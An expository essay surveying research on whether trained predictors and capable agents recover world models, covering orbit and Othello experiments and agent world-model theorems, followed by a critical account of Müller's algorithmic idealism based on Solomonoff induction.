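In 2024, Vafa and colleagues reported that a network that predicted taxi routes well had an incoherent map of the streets. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and a different group, including Chang, give a trained network a small amount of data from a new task and see how it extrapolates, instead of reading its internal activity. If the network has learned the hidden state, it should give the same answer for two histories that lead to the same state, and usually different answers for histories that lead to different states.

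Their main example is planetary motion. They used Newton's laws to simulate ten million solar systems, leaving out the planets' slight pull on each other, and recorded the positions of the sun and planets at regular intervals. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins about two million kilometres wide and treated each bin as a token. They then trained a network with 109 million parameters on 20 billion tokens to predict the next token. On solar systems it hadn't seen, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit.

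Vafa and colleagues then trained this network further to predict the gravitational force on a planet. For our solar system, they supplied 1 per cent of the true forces, and the network predicted the rest poorly. They also trained it on force strengths from 10,000 solar systems and used a program to search for the formula that best matched its predictions. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to the two masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance. Across five samples of solar systems, the search found five different formulas, none of them Newton's. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m)), where m is one of the masses. A comparison model given the true state, including the masses, recovered Newton's law every time.

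The comparison may be somewhat unfair. The force on a planet is proportional to its mass, but a light planet's mass barely affects its path around a heavy sun, so the network had little chance of inferring the masses from positions alone. This doesn't fully explain the result, because three of the five formulas also leave out distance, which depends only on the positions. In a separate test with 100 small data sets, the network's outputs were similar for orbits in very different states and different for orbits in very similar states.

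The same method gave mixed results in two simpler worlds. One was Othello, with 20 million games as training data. In the other, a walker moves left, moves right or stays put on a line of five positions. The table shows the scores for transformers, the network design behind most language models, and LSTMs, an older design that reads a sequence one step at a time and updates a memory. A score of 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

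| World | Network | Same state, same answer | Different states, different answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Othello | Transformer, untrained | 0.708 | 0.843 |
| Othello | Transformer, trained to predict moves | 0.703 | 0.624 |
| Line of five | Transformer, untrained | 0.268 | 0.742 |
| Line of five | Transformer, trained to predict moves | 0.483 | 0.677 |
| Line of five | LSTM, untrained | 0.456 | 0.718 |
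| Line of five | LSTM, trained to predict moves | 0.782 | 0.921 |

Learning to predict Othello moves made the transformer no better at treating identical boards alike and worse at telling different boards apart. In the line task, prediction helped the LSTM on both measures but the transformer on only one. All the trained networks predicted well by the usual test, which checks whether the move given the highest probability is legal. It was legal about 90 per cent of the time in Othello and always in the line task. The test is weak in the line task because staying put is always legal, so a network could pass by choosing it every time.

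Vafa and colleagues suggest that the networks group together states that allow the same next moves. When they trained an Othello network to draw the board, its drawings often had tiles in the wrong places but exactly the right legal moves. On the line, the three middle positions all allow the same moves, so training a network to predict one step ahead does little to make it label them differently. These distinctions matter for other tasks. Networks that scored better on the two measures were also better at learning new tasks that depended on the board, such as judging which player had more tiles.

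### Did the network have a fair chance to find Newton's law?

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame the design of the orbit experiment more than prediction itself. Dividing positions into bins removed the information about which positions are close together. The network represented each bin with numbers that were random at first, so it had to learn during training that bin 3,000 is closer to bin 3,001 than to bin 6,000. In the network that Vafa's group released, Liu and colleagues could recover each coordinate from these numbers with an R² of only about 0.86, and points on a circular orbit appeared as four blurred clumps. A network that represents position so poorly would struggle to calculate distances, let alone a force that depends on the square of the distance.

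They studied the problem on a simpler task, predicting points on a wave. Doubling the number of bins made the unexplained part of the position about 2.5 times as large, while doubling the amount of data divided it by about 2.2. Keeping the unexplained part the same size with twice as many bins therefore takes more than twice as much data.

Using the coordinates directly would avoid the bins, but Vafa and colleagues had found that this worked less well. Liu and colleagues attribute the difficulty to small errors, which accumulate when a network feeds its own predictions back in. They added noise to the positions during training so the network would learn to cope with them. Coordinates then gave better predictions than bins at every amount of data they tested. This comparison used a simplified set of orbits, with one planet around a fixed sun of constant strength, so it doesn't repeat the original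 experiment exactly.

With these changes, the network learned to fit ellipses to the orbits, as Johannes Kepler did before Newton. It represented forces only when Liu and colleagues also restricted how far back it could look. The reason is easiest to see from the usual approximation for motion over a short time step Δt:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

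To predict a planet's next position from only the last two, a network has to compute the acceleration, the force divided by the planet's mass. If it is given a long stretch of the orbit, it can instead fit an ellipse and continue along it without using forces.

Liu and colleagues show that a network trained to predict can learn to represent forces, but that whether it does depends on more than the training objective. They chose the short window because they knew that Newton's laws depend only on the recent past. Someone who didn't know the laws would have had less reason to choose it.

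An ideal agent using Solomonoff induction would face a similar choice. Since the simulated planets don't pull on each other, a program that traces ellipses and a program that calculates forces can print the same positions, apart from rounding. If the agent received only these positions, it would always favour the shorter program. Real planets attract each other, which pulls them slightly off their ellipses, so precise observations of a real solar system could lead the agent to favour the force program.

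The experiments can't show that Solomonoff induction would make the same mistakes as the networks. A computer program generated the orbits, so by the convergence theorem an agent using Solomonoff induction would learn to predict them. A trained network has finite data and computing power, and training gives it at most an approximate preference for simple rules, so it may miss a short program that predicts all its training data. For the same reason, a network that finds the hidden state doesn't show that Solomonoff induction would favour the program that describes it.

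### What must a capable agent know?

An agent that has to act might need to know more about the world than one that only predicts. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem of this kind. It assumes a world with a finite number of states, where the current state and the agent's action determine the probability of each next state, and where the agent can reach any state from any other. The agent can pursue goals that consist of up to n steps in sequence, or a choice between several such sequences. For every such goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

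Anyone who can give this agent goals and watch its choices can then work out the probabilities that govern its world. If P is the probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state, the error in the estimate is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For a perfect agent and a probability of 1/2, the error is at most 0.1 when n is 51 and at most 0.01 when n is 5,001. If the agent achieves only half the best possible success rate, the limit for n = 51 rises to 0.14.

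The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose a lever opens a door with probability 0.35. Before pulling the lever 20 times, the agent presses a red button to bet that the door will open at most k times, or a blue button to bet that it will open more than k times. A perfect agent picks the likelier outcome, so it presses blue when k is 6 or less and red when k is 7 or more. An observer who sees the choice change at 7 can estimate the probability as 7/20, or 0.35, without the agent ever stating it.

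Richens and colleagues also trained agents in a random world with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee didn't apply. The researchers could still recover the world's probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to achieve longer goals. But they prove that nobody can recover anything about these probabilities from an agent that is optimal only for goals about the next step.

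The theorem assumes that the agent observes the full state of the world at every step, so it doesn't show that an agent must recover anything hidden. Richens and colleagues say it is unclear what an agent with partial observations would have to learn about hidden variables. The theorem also concerns agents that succeed at many goals. A system that only predicts the next state in a fully observed world already outputs these probabilities, so the result would add little.

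*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random and to worlds they can only partly observe. The extended theorem requires the agent to achieve more than half of the best possible success rate. The paper also shows that, for agents that don't choose at random, goals offering a choice between two sequences are enough to recover the probabilities.

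The extended theorem holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. Suppose the lever and the door are in a dark, silent building, and the agent can't tell which room it is in or whether the door has opened. If it acts at random for long enough, it will eventually pull the lever 20 times. Its observations can't help it do better, so the only decision that matters is which button to press at the start, and choosing correctly requires knowing how likely the door is to open.

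The theorem assumes that the agent chooses correctly and shows what can be inferred from those choices. It doesn't explain how the agent could acquire the knowledge it needs. Percepts that never change carry no information about the door, so the agent could choose correctly only by luck or because someone had built the answer into it.

It also relies on goals about the hidden states, which an agent may achieve without ever finding out that it has. Cifuentes points out that the conclusion fails if the goals concern only observations. In the dark building, whether the agent achieves a goal about observations depends only on its actions, so it can be optimal without knowing anything about the door. Cifuentes leaves open how much an observer could recover when the percepts reveal part of the state and the goals concern only the percepts. This case includes AIXI, whose rewards are part of its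 percepts.

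## Could the external world be a consequence of induction?

The experimenters in the previous section knew which hidden world had produced their data and tested whether a predictor could recover it. In *Law without law* (2019), the physicist Markus Müller instead starts with an observer and a rule for what the observer will see next. He tries to derive the appearance of an external world without assuming that one exists.

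He does this because some questions about what a person will experience next seem to have no answer in physics. In *Algorithmic idealism*, Müller (2025) imagines a dying patient who has paid a company to scan her brain and simulate her on a computer. She asks her doctor whether she will really wake up in the simulation. The doctor replies that there is a human being now and there will be a computer running a simulation later, and that there is nothing more to know. Asking the simulated patient wouldn't help, because she would say yes either way. Müller thinks the question deserves an answer, and he wants a single theory that answers it and agrees with ordinary physics.

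### The postulates

The 2019 theory has three postulates:

- At every moment an observer is in some observer state, which corresponds to a finite string of bits. The string covers everything the observer perceives and remembers, consciously or not.
- An observer in state x moves next to x0 or x1. The chance of each is the probability that Solomonoff induction gives to the next bit, rescaled so that the two add up to 1.
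- The theory predicts only what holds for every choice of universal machine.

Müller uses the same formula as in the first section but gives it a different meaning. In ordinary Solomonoff induction, M(xa)/M(x) is how strongly an agent should believe that a comes next in a stream that something else produces. Müller treats it as the chance that a actually comes next. His example is an insect crawling over the edge of a table. The insect has a large chance of falling next even if it is too stupid to hold beliefs, because its nervous system may contain enough information to reveal the edge.

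The 2025 version, which Müller calls algorithmic idealism, is more general and has two postulates. The first is that there is a set of "self states", the patterns that one can be at a given moment, and that everything we can infer about an agent's past or future depends only on its present pattern. The second is that the next pattern has the likelihood that a universal method of induction would assign it, given the present one. The 2019 theory becomes one version of this framework, the bit model. Its observers, unrealistically, never forget, because each state contains all the earlier ones.

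In both versions, an agent has no location. If ten brains are in exactly the same state as yours, you are the pattern they share rather than any one of them.

### From induction to a lawful process

Müller's main result describes what happens if the bits follow the universal prior itself, whereas Solomonoff's convergence theorem assumes that a computable process μ produces them.

Take all the infinite streams on which the predictions of Solomonoff induction converge on μ's probabilities. By the original theorem, μ produces a stream of this kind with probability 1. The universal prior includes μ with a weight of at least 2^-K(μ), so it gives any set of streams at least that fraction of the probability that μ gives it. Therefore

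P(the observer's chances converge to those of μ) ≥ 2^-K(μ)

An observer who follows the postulates has at least a 1 in 1,024 chance of having, in the long run, the same probabilities as if a particular 10-bit process were producing the bits. For a 20-bit process, the minimum chance is about 1 in a million.

A simpler theorem shows why regularities last. It applies to any yes-or-no test that a computer can carry out on a state, such as whether at least 90 per cent of the bits so far are ones, provided that a "yes" can always be followed by another "yes". As an unbroken run of "yes" continues, the chance of a "no" approaches zero, and the chances of a "no" at each step add up to a finite total. For a test that takes 20 bits to describe, that total is at most about 14 plus a constant that depends on the machine. A test that reverses its meaning after a billion steps also satisfies the theorem,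 but it takes more bits to describe, so it generally becomes reliable more slowly.

Müller's main theorem assumes that an observer's chances converge to those of some computable process, but he doesn't know whether they must. He hopes to justify the assumption with a theory he is still working on, which allows forgetting. In it, an observer who lost most of her memory would get another opportunity to settle into a lawful process. If each attempt had a one in a thousand chance of success, the probability of at least one success in 5,000 attempts would be 99.3 per cent.

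The theorem also gives only a minimum probability for each process. It doesn't determine how the total is divided between the simple processes and the far more numerous complicated ones.

Another difficulty is that the simplest processes are nothing like our world. With the 5-bit coin from the first section, endless noise has a probability of at least 1/32, while the 1,300-bit program for a camera's feed gives its world a lower bound of only 2^-1300. An observer who started with an empty state should therefore expect a much duller world than ours. Müller can reply that hardly any observer states belong to anyone who could wonder about this, and that if a state contains a rich and orderly record, a lawful process is the best explanation of it. This explains why an orderly record is likely to stay orderly, but not why anyone has such a record.

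### Why the process looks like a world

Suppose the chances for the next state of an observer called Alice have converged to those of a simple process. A short program then makes a machine read random bits, compute in its working memory, and occasionally print a bit, which becomes the next bit of Alice's state. Alice can't calculate her chances from the universal prior, because it is uncomputable. She can make much better predictions by modelling the machine's working memory, which contains far more than her own bits. If part of the memory represents a brick falling towards her foot, it explains the pain she is about to feel.

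Müller argues that this process is what Alice would call her external world. Its laws are simple because the program is short. He calls the rule for extracting her state from the process a locator function. It serves as both the pointer and the bridge rule.

The process also has a simple beginning. If Alice uses the laws to work backwards, she generally finds simpler and simpler states, because earlier on the machine had read fewer random bits and done less computing. She eventually reaches the moment when the program started, which she might call the Big Bang. This may be long before the machine printed anything for her.

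Müller thinks this removes the puzzle of why our universe began in a state of very low entropy. He points out that, for any computable probability distribution, average Kolmogorov complexity is close to entropy. But this holds only on average, and a single state can have a short description and still look disordered. For example, a short program could take the starting positions of gas particles from the digits of pi, and the gas would look as thoroughly mixed as one with random positions. Müller's argument makes a simple beginning likely, but he needs a further step to show that this beginning would have very low entropy.

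Alice shouldn't expect to find tapes or binary digits in her world, because she could describe the same process as a Turing machine or as a grid of cells, much as physicists can use different coordinates for the same region of space. Müller calls the computations behind our experience convenient fictions and doesn't claim that a machine somewhere carries them out. A galaxy beyond the horizon would presumably exist only as part of the best model of someone's experience, whereas a scientific realist would want it to exist independently of anyone's experience.

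The theory also has to agree with physics where physics already works. Müller imagines dividing everything within a kilometre of sea level into cubes a nanometre wide, recording roughly what each contains, and treating the record as a self state. The record would include fossils, astronomical photographs and the contents of libraries. A brilliant team with enormous computing power could work out the laws of physics from it and predict how it would change. If those laws are computable, Solomonoff induction would also make the right predictions in the long run, even without information about what the bits mean. The theory therefore predicts the same future for "Earth" as physics does, and the same argument applies to a hard disk or half of a mammal's brain.

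### Do two observers share a world?

In Müller's examples, a guinea pig called Alice meets another called Bob. Alice's world assigns chances to what will happen in Bob's brain. The postulates also assign chances directly to what any observer in Bob's state will see, without reference to Alice's world. Even if Alice is nearly certain that she will see Bob watch the sun rise tomorrow, that doesn't settle whether an observer in Bob's state is likely to see a sunrise.

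Müller proves that, under certain conditions, Bob's own chances approach those that Alice's world gives him as his record grows. A computable rule must extract Bob's state from Alice's world, and the state must keep growing forever without losing anything. Bob's record is then the output of a computable process, so Solomonoff's original theorem applies to it. Müller calls this convergence the emergence of objective reality.

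The agreement can fail when Bob's state is too simple. Suppose it takes 1,300 bits to specify the laws of Alice's world and locate Bob in it, but only 200 bits to describe his present state. A program that prints this state and then continues in some unrelated way might take 220 bits, which gives it 2^1080 times the weight of the program for Alice's world. The chances of what Bob experiences next then have little to do with what Alice sees happen to him. Müller supports this comparison with an informal argument but hasn't proved exactly when the agreement fails.

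In 2019 he called such a Bob a "probabilistic zombie". He later changed the name to "changeling", after the creature that replaces a child in folklore, because "zombie" suggests a lack of consciousness. The Bob Alice continues to see may be fully conscious, and he remembers being the earlier Bob, but his experiences are very unlikely for an observer in the earlier Bob's state.

Even when the theorem applies, Alice and Bob agree only about chances. If a coin toss has a probability of 1/2 in Alice's world, an observer in Bob's state also has a 1/2 chance of seeing heads. But when Alice sees Bob looking at heads, the observer who was in Bob's state could still have seen tails under the postulates, because each observer's next state depends only on that observer's present state, not on what the other observer sees.

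Müller finds some support for this in quantum physics. He describes a thought experiment by Bong and colleagues with four observers, two of whom treat the other two as quantum systems and measure them. If the outcomes follow quantum theory, influences don't travel faster than light, and the experimenters can choose their measurements freely, then no single probability distribution can cover what all four observers see. The last two assumptions are natural, but physicists can avoid the conclusion by giving up either one, so the result permits Müller's view without requiring it.

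Müller rejects the charge that his theory is solipsistic. He calls it maximally non-solipsistic because, on his view, every self state exists as a mathematical pattern, and physical existence is not something a self state could have or lack. But the theory assumes other minds in its first postulate, which treats every self state as something that one can be. The theorem then shows when the future of such a state matches what Alice observes. Müller gives no argument to someone who doubts that the pattern in Bob's brain comes with any experience.

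### Boltzmann brains

Suppose the universe is so large that random fluctuations assemble 10^90 brains in exactly Bob's present state, with false memories of life on a planet. There is only one ordinary Bob, who will go on seeing his planet, while the others will see something chaotic. If Bob thinks he is equally likely to be any of these brains, he should expect chaos. Some cosmologists argue that, because we don't see chaos, models of the universe with so many of these Boltzmann brains must be wrong.

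Müller replies that Bob isn't any one of these brains, so it makes no sense to ask which one he is. Bob can still ask whether his next experience will be orderly or chaotic. The answer depends on his state, not on how many brains share it, so cosmologists can't use the absence of chaos to reject a model.

To show that order is more likely, Müller compares programs that read Bob's state out of the universe. One follows the ordinary Bob through his life. Another scans the universe and reads whatever brains the fluctuations produce. The second program may be just as short, but it would almost never produce Bob's particular memories. If his state is ten million bits long and each bit is random, the probability is 2^-10,000,000. A program could instead search for a fluctuation that exactly matches Bob's state, but it would have to contain a complete description of that state. Müller concludes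 that the Boltzmann brains are irrelevant to what anyone will experience.

The argument against the searching program is weaker than it looks, because the shortest description of Bob's state probably runs the ordinary world until it produces him, and the searching program can use this description too. If the instruction to find a copy elsewhere and follow it adds only 100 bits, order is 2^100 times as likely as chaos. That margin is still overwhelming, but it comes from those 100 bits rather than the length of Bob's memories. The number of brains still makes little difference, because specifying one out of 10^90 takes about 299 more bits, which cancels their number, as with the thousand copies in the fourth section.

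### Switching off a simulation, or changing it

Suppose you simulate a world in which intelligent life evolves, and you watch one of its inhabitants, Charlie. Her memories are rich enough for induction to recover her world's laws. If you shut the computer down, Charlie disappears from your screen, but Müller argues that the probabilities of what she will experience next stay almost exactly the same, because they depend only on her state, which still fits those laws. On his view, she should therefore expect her world to continue. He compares shutting down the simulation to destroying a film, which doesn't harm its characters.

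Now suppose that instead of shutting the simulation down, you put a giant pink rabbit in a spacesuit next to Charlie's house without changing her state. The Charlie on your screen is astonished. But if adding the rabbit to the laws of her world takes 50 bits, an observer in Charlie's earlier state is 2^50 times as likely to see an ordinary garden as to see the rabbit. The Charlie on your screen therefore no longer shows what that observer will probably see.

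Both answers assume that nothing from outside has entered the simulation before. Müller calls a simulation closed if it receives only its program and random bits, and open if it also receives information from outside. If programmers interfere regularly, their actions leave traces in Charlie's memory, and the shortest explanation of her state will eventually include the programmers' world. Their actions then affect the probabilities of what she experiences next, so after enough rabbits have appeared, she should expect more.

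Switching off an open simulation would therefore be more like a death in the ordinary world. Müller's example is a meteorite that has a 99 per cent chance of hitting Bob. Alice will probably see him die, but the postulates always give Bob a next state, so he can't experience the end. If his chance of survival in the world they share is too low, other processes determine his future. Müller can't say what Bob would experience, but suspects that he would lose most of his memory and start again.

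The theory's postulates assume this immortality, because Müller's rescaling removes the probability that the stream stops. Wyeth suggested treating such a stop as death.

He also argues that running a closed simulation with a tortured inhabitant does no harm, because the process exists mathematically and gives the inhabitant the same chance of suffering whether or not anyone runs it. In an open simulation, he argues, the programmers share responsibility for what happens, and torture is a real crime. Even someone who was 90 per cent sure of this theory would have good reason not to run the closed simulation, since a 10 per cent chance of torturing someone is serious.

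Müller's view also changes the question of whether we live in a simulation. In the fourth section, the answer depended on which program was shorter. For Müller, a closed simulation and an unsimulated world with the same laws give an observer the same chances of each future experience, so there is no fact about which of them the observer is in. He thinks we can still meaningfully ask whether the Moon will suddenly turn into a laughing creature who claims to have created us. He expects induction to make this very unlikely, however many simulations exist, but he hasn't proved this.

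He answers that the dying patient may well experience the simulated world, but only if it is simple enough to be a likely continuation of her present state. A paradise designed around her wishes would probably be too complicated. If the simulated world is simple enough, she may not have needed to pay the company, because that world exists mathematically whatever the company does.

### What could count against the theory?

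The third postulate restricts the theory to predictions that hold on every universal machine. Müller presents this as the next step in a historical progression, in which Newton's theory predicted definite outcomes, quantum theory predicts only probabilities, and Müller's theory doesn't fix even the probabilities. An advantage of the restriction is that the coding of observer states into bits matters less. For example, swapping all the zeros and ones leaves the set of permitted priors unchanged.

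But the theory's guarantees are about the long run, and the questions that motivated it are about what happens next. If an observer's chances came from the machine V in the second section, she would almost certainly see only zeros after midnight, whereas on an ordinary machine she would almost certainly not. By the third postulate, the theory therefore makes no prediction about midnight. A strange choice of machine can also reverse the odds of 2^50 against the rabbit and 2^100 against the Boltzmann brains. Müller insists that one must choose a machine and keep it. This limits the total effect of a strange choice, but it doesn't help the patient, who wants to know about one particular moment.

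Convergence can also be uneven on a fixed machine. If an observer has seen nothing but n ones, the chance that a zero comes next is about 2^-K(n). For most n this is roughly 1/n, but it is much larger when n has a short description. If 10^100 takes 20 bits to describe, the chance of a zero after that many ones is about one in a million. Müller notes that an observer would typically miss these exceptions because they are rare.

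Nobody can check the private predictions from outside. *Algorithmic Idealism* (2026), Müller's updated web version of the 2025 paper, argues that we should trust them if the same theory succeeds with predictions that everyone can check. But the theory is designed to agree with physics in ordinary experiments, so success there can't favour it over physics. It does offer an explanation for why there are simple laws, which physics takes for granted. However, someone who believes in a real external world and gives simpler worlds a higher prior probability would also expect simple laws.

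Some observations would count against the theory. If engineers found a physical device that could reliably determine which programs eventually halt, Müller could no longer use the computability of physics to argue that induction agrees with it. He regards quantum theory as the more important test, because a successful version of his theory should predict some distinctively quantum results.

Müller sketches how forgetting might produce one of them. Physicists test pairs of distant measurements with a score that can't exceed 2 if the results come from ordinary shared causes, while quantum theory allows scores of up to about 2.83. In his example, the process behind Alice's experiment keeps the score within 2, but half of the runs return her to her earlier state, with no memory of the run. The runs she remembers are a biased selection, and their score is 4. He also argues that, as in quantum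 theory, she couldn't use these correlations to send signals faster than light.

Müller admits that the derivation is fairly speculative, since it assumes a theory of forgetting that he doesn't yet have. A score of 4 is also higher than quantum theory permits. To predict what physicists observe, the finished theory would have to explain why the score never exceeds 2.83.
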